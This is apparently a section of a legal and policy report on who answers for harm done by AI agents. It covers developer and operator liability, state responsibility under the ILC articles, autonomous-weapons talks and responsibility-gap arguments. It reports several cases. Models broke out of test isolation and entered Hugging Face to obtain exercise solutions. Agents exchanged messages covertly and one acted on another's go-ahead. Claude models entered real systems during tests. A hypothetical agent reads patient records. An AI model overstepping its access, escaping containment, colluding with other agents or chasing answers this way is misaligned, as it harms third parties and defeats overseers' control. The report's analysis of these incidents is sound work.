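Anthropic had reported more serious incidents earlier in the year, in environments that another company had partly built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

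In these cases the models did roughly what people had asked, but to the wrong targets. The partner built the environment, while Anthropic wrote the misleading prompt, ran the models without their usual safeguards and kept the transcripts. Either company could have found the mistake by trying to open a public web page from inside the test. How to divide the blame between them depends on what they had told each other, which an outsider can't know. The UNESCO recommendation doesn't specify how to divide it. The companies' contract may, but it can't bind the organisations whose systems Claude entered.

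The search for these incidents also shows that tracing depends heavily on the company that holds the records. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed some in which the model turned out to have internet access. Its staff came across those in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and found no further cases of similar severity. A letting agency or a shipping firm could not run a search on that scale, and a victim has no access to the transcripts.

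Developer and operator can also be entirely separate in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The operator there was a government body, so tracing responsibility also means deciding when a state is responsible for what an agent does.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it offers the public, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. Despite having more than 17,000 recorded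 events, it couldn't identify the model behind them.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had been working on exercises in a test of hacking ability, in an environment meant to be isolated. They broke out of it and into Hugging Face to get the solutions. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do.

OpenAI was both developer and operator, as Anthropic was, so there is little doubt now about which company was responsible. But for five days the victim, Hugging Face, had detailed logs of the act and nobody to hold to account. This illustrates Srinivasan's (2026) point that even perfect logs cannot connect a harmful action to the responsible party unless something also ties the agent to that party. If the models had belonged to someone less willing to come forward, the tracing might have ended at the first step.

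#### Whose goal it was

OpenAI set the exercises, but the agents also took goals from one another, according to its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages. One hesitated over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others declined to take part.

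When one agent gets its instruction from another, the second step has to continue until it identifies who ran the instructing agent. Here that was OpenAI again. If a different company's agent had given the go-ahead, the list would have included a second company, and none of the four texts has a rule for dividing responsibility between the two.

The models' environment also involved other parties. OpenAI's test setup included another company's software, which had a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face's own systems had flaws as well, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the internet. A court might reduce the damages awarded to Hugging Face because of the flaws in its systems. But it would be strange to treat any of these parties as the main cause, since none of them set the models to work.

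#### What OpenAI could foresee

OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Read alone, that sounds like a defence, and the unknown software flaws would support it. The rest of OpenAI's account makes the defence hard to sustain:

- An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was.
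- OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system it has now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.
- In a later experiment, the setup that ChatGPT's customers use lowered the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the exercises that they discussed in their messages, 93% came from those 198.

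OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the kind of event, though not the route it took. In its favour, it had tested the isolation beforehand, and it concedes with hindsight that it missed warnings. But many legal systems treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, so it may not matter that the warning never reached the right managers. If a duty begins when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, the drafter should specify whose awareness counts. OpenAI became aware on 20 July on the narrowest reading, when its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face, but on the broadest reading it had been aware since May that its isolation was failing.

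Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that juries may also regard unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the harder problem of whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The Hugging Face case is not yet a good example of this problem, because OpenAI had precautions that it did not use. If every monitor had been running and the agents had still got out, Hugging Face might have recovered nothing under a fault rule.

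#### A model that nobody will ever release

The main model in the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This exposes a weakness in the Council of Europe convention, which exempts research on a system until the system becomes available for use. The exemption might never end for a model that stays inside the company.

The convention could cover such a model only through its proviso on tests that could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's agents obtained some private data, so the right to privacy could be affected. After late May, the company could hardly have argued that its tests could not reach other people's data. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports that the European debate on liability now includes harm during testing and before commercial deployment.

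### Four parties in four countries

Companies that sell agents largely get their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Many ordinary incidents will therefore involve several parties. Anthropic and OpenAI appear so often in the lists above because they were testing their own models.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in the United States trains a model, and a company in Ukraine builds it into an agent for property managers. A Norwegian company operates the agent and sells the service to letting agencies abroad, including one in a fourth country, which has not signed the convention. A clerk at that agency tells the agent to complete a flat applicant's file by five o'clock. The applicant's former employer doesn't reply to the agent's messages, so the agent looks for information elsewhere,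 gets into a clinic's patient records and adds her diagnosis to the file. The landlord reads it and turns her down.

The act is the entry into the clinic's records, and the harm is the loss of her privacy and of the flat. The second and third steps give this result:

| Party | What it set | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (United States) | The training | Train the model to stop at a restriction, and tell builders how often it fails to |
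| Agent builder (Ukraine) | The scaffold and its default permissions | Restrict the agent to systems that the task requires |
| Operator (Norway) | The agent's accounts and the monitoring | Require a person's approval before new kinds of information enter a file |
| User (fourth country) | The goal and the deadline | Read the file before passing it on |

Each of the four could have prevented at least part of the harm, though none of them chose the clinic. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their reports, a developer or builder can hardly claim that they couldn't have foreseen an agent working around an obstacle. The clerk had much less reason to expect it, but she might have noticed that a file about a flat contained a diagnosis.

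For the fourth step, we assume that the convention is in force and that the United States, Ukraine and Norway have ratified it, with whatever declarations they had made by October 2026.

| Text | Where its answer stops | What it leaves to national law |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | At the user: the other three are accountable according to their roles | Whether the letting agency owes anything, and how the other three divide the loss |
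| UNESCO Recommendation | After the user: all four answer according to their roles, but no share is fixed | How much each of them owes, and how the applicant collects it abroad |
| Resolution 78/265 | Before the developer: it mainly addresses states, and encourages companies to obey applicable law | Who is liable in the first place |
| Council of Europe convention | At each state's choice of measures: these may differ for the developer, builder and operator, and the user's country has no duty | Which liability rule applies to each company |

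The UNESCO recommendation extends responsibility furthest along the chain, but it is not binding. The convention would bind three of the four countries, but the obligations differ by country. Under its declaration, Norway would have to ensure that the operator can be held to account, while Ukraine could rely on voluntary measures for the builder. The United States has not yet declared how it would treat the developer.

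### What national law leaves open

The applicant now has to find a court that will hear her case, the court has to decide which country's law applies, and she then has to prove her claim. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* explains that traditional legal frameworks usually require human intent, foreseeable harm or clear causation, and that AI systems either lack these or make them hard to define. Foreseeability is the easiest of the three to show against the developer, because of the public reports. Causation is harder, because the developer can reply that the agent would not have reached the clinic if the builder had restricted it or the operator had checked the file.

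Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers. The hypothetical chain suggests why developers are hard to hold liable. The developer made its decisions months before the harm, and two other companies made theirs afterward. The developer has no contract with the applicant, and the test results that would show what it knew are on its own servers.

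This gap matters more in the United States because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents, and *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also argues that existing law is inadequate. Developers have little reason to take care under such a policy if claimants usually lose.

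Srinivasan explains that California's statute AB 316 prevents people from disclaiming responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy. The American developer therefore could not defend itself there by saying that the agent acted by itself. But the applicant would still have to show that the developer was at fault and that its fault caused her loss. Srinivasan also finds that the law has no rule for dividing liability when several developers' agents work together without direct human authorisation.

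The EU also has a gap, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses with Jahangir what the withdrawal left unresolved and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concludes that AI largely fits traditional liability law and is less disruptive than many assume. The false tip supports him, because one company controlled everything and an ordinary negligence claim would have worked if the police had suffered a loss. The chain is a harder case for his view. Fault and causation still apply, but the applicant needs evidence from three foreign companies to prove them. Herbosch can therefore be right that the existing concepts apply, even if Rossini is right about the results.

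The gap is awkward because it affects the developer, who knows most about the model. No one else in the chain could have tested the model across thousands of tasks before anyone built an agent on it. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes that society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover, understand and reduce the risks of their own models, and argues that liability after the event is inadequate without regulation beforehand.

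The applicant will probably sue the letting agency, the only party in her own country. The agency's clerk typed one sentence and set a deadline. If the court finds the agency careless for passing on the file, the agency may have to pay for the whole loss and then seek repayment from the Norwegian operator under a contract the operator wrote. If the court finds that a clerk could not have expected an agent to enter a clinic's records, the applicant has to bring a new claim abroad or bear the loss herself.

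## Deciding when a state answers for what an agent does

The letting agency in the last example and the three companies behind it would answer under national law. A government that runs an agent may also have to answer to other governments under international law. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, is part of a government department, so if an agent it was testing got into another country's official systems, that country could complain to the United Kingdom itself.

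The rules on state responsibility are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts who codify and develop international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as law that binds every state. If an AI treaty has no rules of its own on state responsibility, these articles apply by default.

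### Breach and attribution

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The obligation must come from outside these articles, such as from a human rights treaty. Boutin (2023) explains in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can be responsible for a breach that causes no damage, and that damage without a breach does not make it responsible under these articles.

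Three routes to attribution matter most for agents:

- **Organs (Article 4).** The conduct of ministries, courts, armed forces and other state bodies is the state's conduct.
- **Public authority (Article 5).** The same applies to people and companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, while they are acting in that capacity.
- **Instructions or control (Article 8).** The conduct of anyone else counts if they are in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

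Under Article 7, a state also answers for the conduct of its organs and of holders of public authority when they exceed their powers or disobey orders. The article does not mention people who fall under Article 8.

All three routes require human conduct. Boutin reads the articles as covering only what human beings do, alone or in groups. A lawyer therefore has to attribute to the state what people did with an agent, such as deciding to run it, rather than the agent's own login or deletion.

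### One intrusion, three operators

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem asks what happens if a state's defensive AI interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Suppose an agent that blocks attacks on a network traces one to a server abroad, gets in with a default password and shuts the server down. The attackers had hijacked the server from a neighbouring country's electoral commission, which can't register voters for two days as a result.

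| Who runs the agent | Route to the state | Does the state answer for the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | Article 4 | Yes |
| A contractor with public powers under a statute | Article 5, with Article 7 | Yes, while it is exercising those powers |
| A contractor that only supplies a service | Article 8 | Only if the ministry instructed or controlled this operation |
| A private bank | None | No, but it may answer for failing to supervise the bank |

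The ministry's case is the easiest. Nobody there chose the server, but officials switched the agent on and connected it to the internet. If an official had shut the server down against orders, Article 7 would attribute that act to the state. It would be odd if the state could avoid responsibility by using software instead.

The contractor's case depends on the company's legal relationship with the state, whether or not it uses AI. If a statute gives the company the power to defend public networks, the state answers for how the company uses that power, even when the company exceeds it. If the company only has a service contract, the neighbour has to show that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its control. The ministry told the contractor to block attacks on its own network, which is lawful. According to the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful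 instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that those people will carry them out unlawfully. The neighbour could still complain about how the ministry chose and tested the agent, since procurement is the ministry's own conduct.

The bank's conduct is not attributable to the state, even if the bank holds a banking licence. Real incidents so far have been of this type. Van Benthem cites press reports from September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Because OpenAI is a private company, the reported hack is not an act of the United States under the articles.

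The table assumes that the shutdown breached an obligation, which some states would deny. Van Benthem takes two tests from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A state violates another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. Registering voters is surely such a function. Van Benthem assumes for her analysis that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, which the United Kingdom doubts. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the disagreement as a trade-off in which a binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but restricts its own operations abroad. If the rule does not exist, the neighbour has to find another obligation that the ministry breached, because attribution alone does not make a state responsible.

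### Why the injured state may prefer a tool

If the agent is the ministry's instrument, the ministry shut down the server, just as an army is responsible for a missile it fires even if the missile veers off course. Some scholars Boutin cites find attribution straightforward for a similar reason. The armed forces are a state organ, so their acts are the state's whether or not they use AI.

Treating the agent as an actor could leave the neighbour worse off. Boutin considers this approach for future systems so autonomous that their link to any human decision becomes too weak. A court might then treat the AI itself as acting on the state's instructions under Article 8, and she suggests that Article 7 could cover actions that go against those instructions. She is wary of the approach because it implies that AI systems are independent subjects, which could support giving them legal personality.

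There is also a practical objection. Because Article 7 does not extend to Article 8, the ministry could argue, as in the contractor's case, that it gave only lawful instructions. The neighbour would then have to prove that the ministry had effective control of the operation. If it did, then under the commentary the state is responsible even if someone ignored particular instructions. If the agent is a tool, the neighbour can skip this dispute.

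The ministry might instead plead *force majeure*. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. The commentary gives the example of a damaged aircraft that strays into foreign airspace. But the excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. A ministry that gives an agent open internet access will find it hard to avoid either exception.

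### Boutin's account of military AI

Boutin thinks attribution is somewhat more complicated than those scholars suggest. She argues that if responsibility requires human conduct, that conduct should also have caused or contributed to the breach. A soldier who formally supervises a system but has no real chance to influence it may have done neither. She therefore looks for the people whose choices affected the outcome, and who they are depends on the system.

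When a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the target, the soldier's conduct is enough for attribution to the state. An air defence system in automatic mode fires at incoming threats faster than its operator can assess them, so the operator's power to abort means little. The relevant conduct is instead the decision to activate the system and the limits commanders set for it. Systems that recommend targets fall in between. An operator can reject each recommendation, but may be unable to evaluate it in time and may simply approve it. The more superficial the approval, the more Boutin relies on the decision to adopt the system.

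Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap at the level of the state, whereas the Just Security piece sees a risk of one. Both decline to attribute the machine's own output to the state, but Boutin is writing about systems that states themselves deploy. For those systems, the Just Security claim that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm is too broad, because the articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of fault. Foreseeability matters when the state's obligation is to take reasonable care, as it usually is for private agents.

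Boutin's causal test isn't in the wording of Article 2, though, and the injured state has to look for evidence of decisions about design and purchase, whose records armies tend to keep secret. The state that deployed the system could also argue that it tested the system thoroughly and that no human choice caused the failure. Boutin would reply that someone still chose to deploy it. If that reply always works, the causal test never clears that state of responsibility, and the injured state could rely on the decision to deploy from the start.

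The part of her account most useful to drafters covers what states must do before anything goes wrong. Since a breach does not require damage, a state can be responsible for how it develops or buys a system. She derives a duty of "compliance-by-design" from existing law, including the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. A state that learns a system can't comply must stop developing it or add enough human involvement to make it comply. A state that buys a system must test it, even if the supplier wants to protect trade secrets.

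These are still duties of diligence. Boutin asks whether military AI is unpredictable enough to justify strict liability instead, and notes that states would have to adopt new rules to establish it.

### Intent, knowledge and control

State responsibility does not generally require intent, but breaching some obligations does. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and individual soldiers usually commit a war crime only if they act with intent or knowledge. An agent treated as a tool can't have either, so if nobody in the state had the intent or knowledge a rule requires, the agent's act can't breach that rule.

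The International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a trend away from intention and towards effects, which AI reinforces because opaque systems make mental states hard to determine. An effects test suits the electoral server example, where the neighbour's loss is the same whether or not the shutdown was deliberate, but applying one to genocide would change what the word means. Drafters can base new obligations on effects, but they would have to amend existing ones that require intention.

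A less obvious problem is that, under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act only if it knows the circumstances. In Boutin's example, a state supplies suggested targets to an ally, which attacks them without proper human approval. The supplier becomes responsible once it knows that approval is lacking, for instance because of recurrent mistakes.

Suppose the supplier uses an agent to read the ally's reports. The agent records forty bad strikes, but no official opens the file. If the agent is merely a tool, the state arguably doesn't know about the strikes, and it can avoid knowing by leaving the reading to software. Boutin notes that the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war is judged by constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known. A drafter can get the same result by treating a state as knowing any information that has been in its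 own systems for a reasonable time.

The tool framing also works less well when attribution depends on a state's control over private operators. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States. Attribution would have required effective control over the operations in which the abuses occurred. By analogy, a state that trains a model and gives it to private firms would probably not control what the firms' agents do. Yet training determines a model's behaviour far more directly than a rebel's, and the state might have built in the tendency that caused the harm. The control test gives little weight to that earlier influence because it concerns who directs an operation.

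### Due diligence for private agents

When nothing connects a private agent to the state, the injured country has to argue that the state failed to take reasonable care. The classic authority is the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

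The Just Security article applies due diligence to AI agents. It says international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory. In the article's view, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states. The "arguably" is warranted because governments dispute whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace.

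Even if it is, the word "knowingly" is hard to apply. Mines stay where they are, so Albania had time to warn the ships. The bank's agent may finish with the electoral server in four minutes, before anyone in government has heard of the intrusion. If the state has to know about the particular intrusion, the duty will only help against agents that continue or repeat it. If knowledge of a serious risk is enough, the public reports from OpenAI and Anthropic considerably strengthen the injured country's case. Australia could argue that a government that had read about the Hugging Face break-in knew what such agents might do, at least for intrusions after July 2026.

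Duties under human rights law start earlier. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties to "take the necessary steps" to give effect to the rights it contains, and Boutin infers that states must regulate private AI companies where necessary. This includes companies with no military business, because many of their products have military uses. She expects governments to shift responsibility to one another when a company operates in several countries, but argues that each state must still take reasonable steps regarding the companies in its own jurisdiction. How far a state owes this protection to people abroad is less settled, so a foreign patient whose records the agent leaked may have a weaker claim than a local one.

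For agents, reasonable steps by a state might include a law that requires testing and restricted access, and an authority that can order an operator to stop. A state that has both and uses them has probably done its duty, so the electoral commission would have to sue the bank under national law.

The injured country also has limited means of enforcement. According to the Just Security article, it can go to an international court where one has jurisdiction, take countermeasures such as sanctions, or turn to the often paralysed Security Council. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has committed a wrongful act, so a government that wrongly attributes a private agent's intrusion to its neighbour may break the law by retaliating.

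### What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

States have discussed responsibility for autonomous machines longest under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

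In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One provides that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another provides that policy measures should not anthropomorphise the technology. Together these two principles apply the tool framing, in its normative sense, to weapons. They predate UNESCO's recommendation by two years and, like it, are not binding.

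The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, expands the earlier wording. It names states, parties to armed conflict and individuals as responsible, and says that "responsibility", as well as accountability, cannot be transferred. It also widens "decisions on the use" of weapons to decisions "with regard to" them, which can include development and purchase. But it still makes people and states responsible for their *decisions*. When a weapon attacks a target that nobody expected, a state could say that it never decided on that attack. Boutin answers that the state decided to deploy the weapon. A drafter could avoid the argument by adding "and for the effects of the system's operation".

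Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, welcomed the sentence on machines but argued that meaningful responsibility is only possible with meaningful human control. This is persuasive for individuals, because it would be unfair to convict an operator who couldn't have stopped the attack. But it is wrong about states if it means that a state is no longer responsible once it loses control. Under Article 4, an army's deployment of a weapon is the state's act, and a state that deploys a weapon it can't control is, if anything, more responsible.

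The expert group adopted its final set of "elements" by consensus on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the elements keep the rule that responsibility for use can't pass to machines. Under the elements, states should also operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

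#### The decision of November 2026

The treaty's review conference endorsed the elements in November. In the early hours of 21 November, it also gave the group a new task, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026). That wording is weaker than the agreement to work on new rules that headlines described. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a text on the screen at about two in the morning still included "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

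The group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group has therefore moved from listing the document's contents to writing it, but it is still undecided whether the document will be binding. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group must recommend a legal form in its 2028 report to the parties, including whether they should adopt a binding protocol. A single state can block that recommendation.

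About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The United States argued that a non-binding text is easier to revise as technology changes and that states can apply it without waiting for ratification. The slow progress of the Council of Europe convention supports the second point. But a non-binding text creates no new obligation that a state could breach, so an injured country would still have to rely on older law.

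The elements also omit a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict. According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted this ban and many states supported it. Under such a ban, a state would breach its obligations by using an unpredictable weapon at all, so the injured country would not have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw the particular attack. Supporters can try again when the group meets in March 2027.

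## Judging whether the tool framing puts responsibility in the wrong place

Existing rules may clearly make a company or state responsible for an agent's actions even when another party should be responsible. Critics of the tool framing think it regularly places responsibility on the wrong party, while its defenders think abandoning it would let the right party escape responsibility. Testing either claim requires a standard for deciding who should be responsible.

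A rule misallocates responsibility if the loss from a harm falls on the victim, on no one connected with the agent (as when taxpayers or insurance customers absorb it), or on someone who could do less to prevent the harm than another party could. A careless victim, however, may fairly bear a share. Judging who could do more also requires weighing the burden of prevention, because a developer could prevent every harm from its product by withdrawing it.

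### What it costs to pick the wrong party

A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. An agent has a 2% chance each year of causing €1,000,000 in harm, so the expected loss is €20,000 a year. The user can cut that chance to 1.5% by spending €4,000 a year on checking the agent's work, or the developer can cut it to 0.5% by spending €10,000 a year on training and testing. Only one of these measures is ever in place.

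| Who pays for the harm | Measure taken | Cost of the measure | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | None | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| The user | The user's | €4,000 | €15,000 | €19,000 |
| The developer | The developer's | €10,000 | €5,000 | €15,000 |

If the user has to pay for the harm, the user will spend €4,000 to save €5,000, and the developer, who owes nothing, has no reason to act. If the developer has to pay instead, it will spend €10,000 to save €15,000. Putting the loss on the user therefore reduces the net saving from €5,000 to €1,000 a year and leaves the harm three times as likely. A drafter who compared only the costs of the two measures would still have chosen the user, whose measure is cheaper.

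If the developer's measure cost more than €14,000, it would be better to place responsibility on the user. In the invoice case, the best measure may have been for the IT department to lock one file.

One form of misallocation can also occur without another. Under a fault rule, a court might find that a developer who spent the €10,000 had been careful enough. The total would still be €15,000, but the victim would bear the remaining €5,000 of expected harm, which she could do nothing to reduce.

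#### When a contract can correct the law

Economists often reply that the parties can bargain their way out of a bad rule. Suppose the law makes the user pay, at an expected cost of €19,000. If the developer took its measure, which costs €10,000, the user's expected cost would fall to €5,000. The user would therefore gain by paying the developer anything up to €14,000, and the developer would accept anything above €10,000. They might settle on €12,000, and the total expected cost would fall to €15,000 even though the law made the wrong party liable.

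*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this reply for the split of responsibility between developer and deployer. The paper leaves that split to contract law because both are usually corporations that can negotiate over the risk.

This is reasonable for a large bank that buys an agent from a large developer. It works less well for the shipping firm, for several reasons:

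- **Standard terms.** A small customer accepts the developer's contract or goes without, and the contract may exclude the developer's liability altogether.
- **Hidden quality.** The customer can't inspect the training, so it can't tell whether it has bought a 0.5% risk or only a promise of one.
- **Shared benefits.** Suppose the training costs €200,000 a year and protects twenty such customers. Together they would gain from paying for it, but none would pay more than €14,000 alone, and each would rather leave the bill to the others.
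- **Shallow pockets.** A user with only €100,000 to lose faces an expected loss of €2,000 a year, so it won't spend €4,000 on checks. It would pay the developer at most €1,500 for the better measure.

The victim is also usually not a party to the contract. The flat applicant whose diagnosis ended up in a letting agency's file had no chance to bargain with anyone. The legal rule matters most for people like her and for small users.

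### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that a machine can leave no one responsible is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which long predates today's agents. It starts from the idea that a person can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

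A machine that keeps learning during use upsets this division, because no manual can specify what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he loses money because he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings. More careful programming could not have removed all such errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

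Most current agents fit only half of this account. Their models don't learn while they work, but their developers can't predict every step either.

The argument is stronger about blame than about compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, whereas *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) separates being open to blame from having a duty to compensate. The law could make the lift's manufacturer pay, as it does a dog's keeper, even if nobody deserves blame for the missed meeting.

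Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. This is true, but a company that has to pay for harm doesn't need that guarantee. It can set prices and buy insurance based on a rate, such as the 2% in the example above.

#### How often a gap can occur

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are common, though he doesn't rule them out. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She can't predict its movements, yet she is plainly to blame when it injures someone. A gap can therefore arise only if everyone involved was careful and meant no harm. Those who worry about gaps would have to explain which careful conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but excusable with an autonomous one.

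The incidents of 2026 mostly support Königs, since OpenAI, for example, had left precautions unused. But he deliberately sets aside harms to which many people contribute, and the flat applicant's case is one of these, because a chain of four companies was behind the file.

The argument from carelessness also depends on foreseeability, as *Mele’s Digital Zygote* points out in discussing whether to blame the developers of neural networks. One response is to blame developers who fall short of accepted standards for training and testing, whether or not they could foresee the particular decision. But this doesn't cover cases where the developer met every standard and the agent still did harm.

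Daniel Tigard goes further than Königs, according to the summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. He argues that there is no responsibility gap, because either responsibility can be traced to a human or nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. This may be a good answer to someone who wants a person to blame, but it doesn't help a freight customer who has lost €30,000, because someone has to bear the loss even if nobody is to blame for it.

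Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A tax-funded scheme would compensate the victim, but the total in the example would stay at €20,000 because neither the user nor the developer would gain by preventing the harm. His argument therefore shows that a fault rule can leave victims unpaid, but not that nobody suitable could pay them.

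### The pull towards the user

A more practical objection is that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for them. The letting agency's clerk, who set a deadline and didn't read a file, could easily be blamed in the same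 way.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues came close to testing the normative sense of the tool framing. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each dividing the fault in two cases of harm involving AI among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

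At first, when the AI could be blamed, 36% of the participants who passed the checks gave it some of the fault. In 71 of these 97 verdicts, the share given to the victim, the user or both rose once the AI was no longer an option. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but reduced the company's to 30%.

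The figure of 73% (71 of 97) rests on the assumption that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. Measured against a baseline in which everyone's share grows in proportion, blame shifted to the victim or the user in only 27% of the verdicts. That is the fairer measure, because it doesn't depend on a prior view of who should bear the AI's share. The participants also worked alone online, without hearing lawyers' arguments or talking to other jurors. Even so, 27% is a lot for a rule meant to keep responsibility with the right people.

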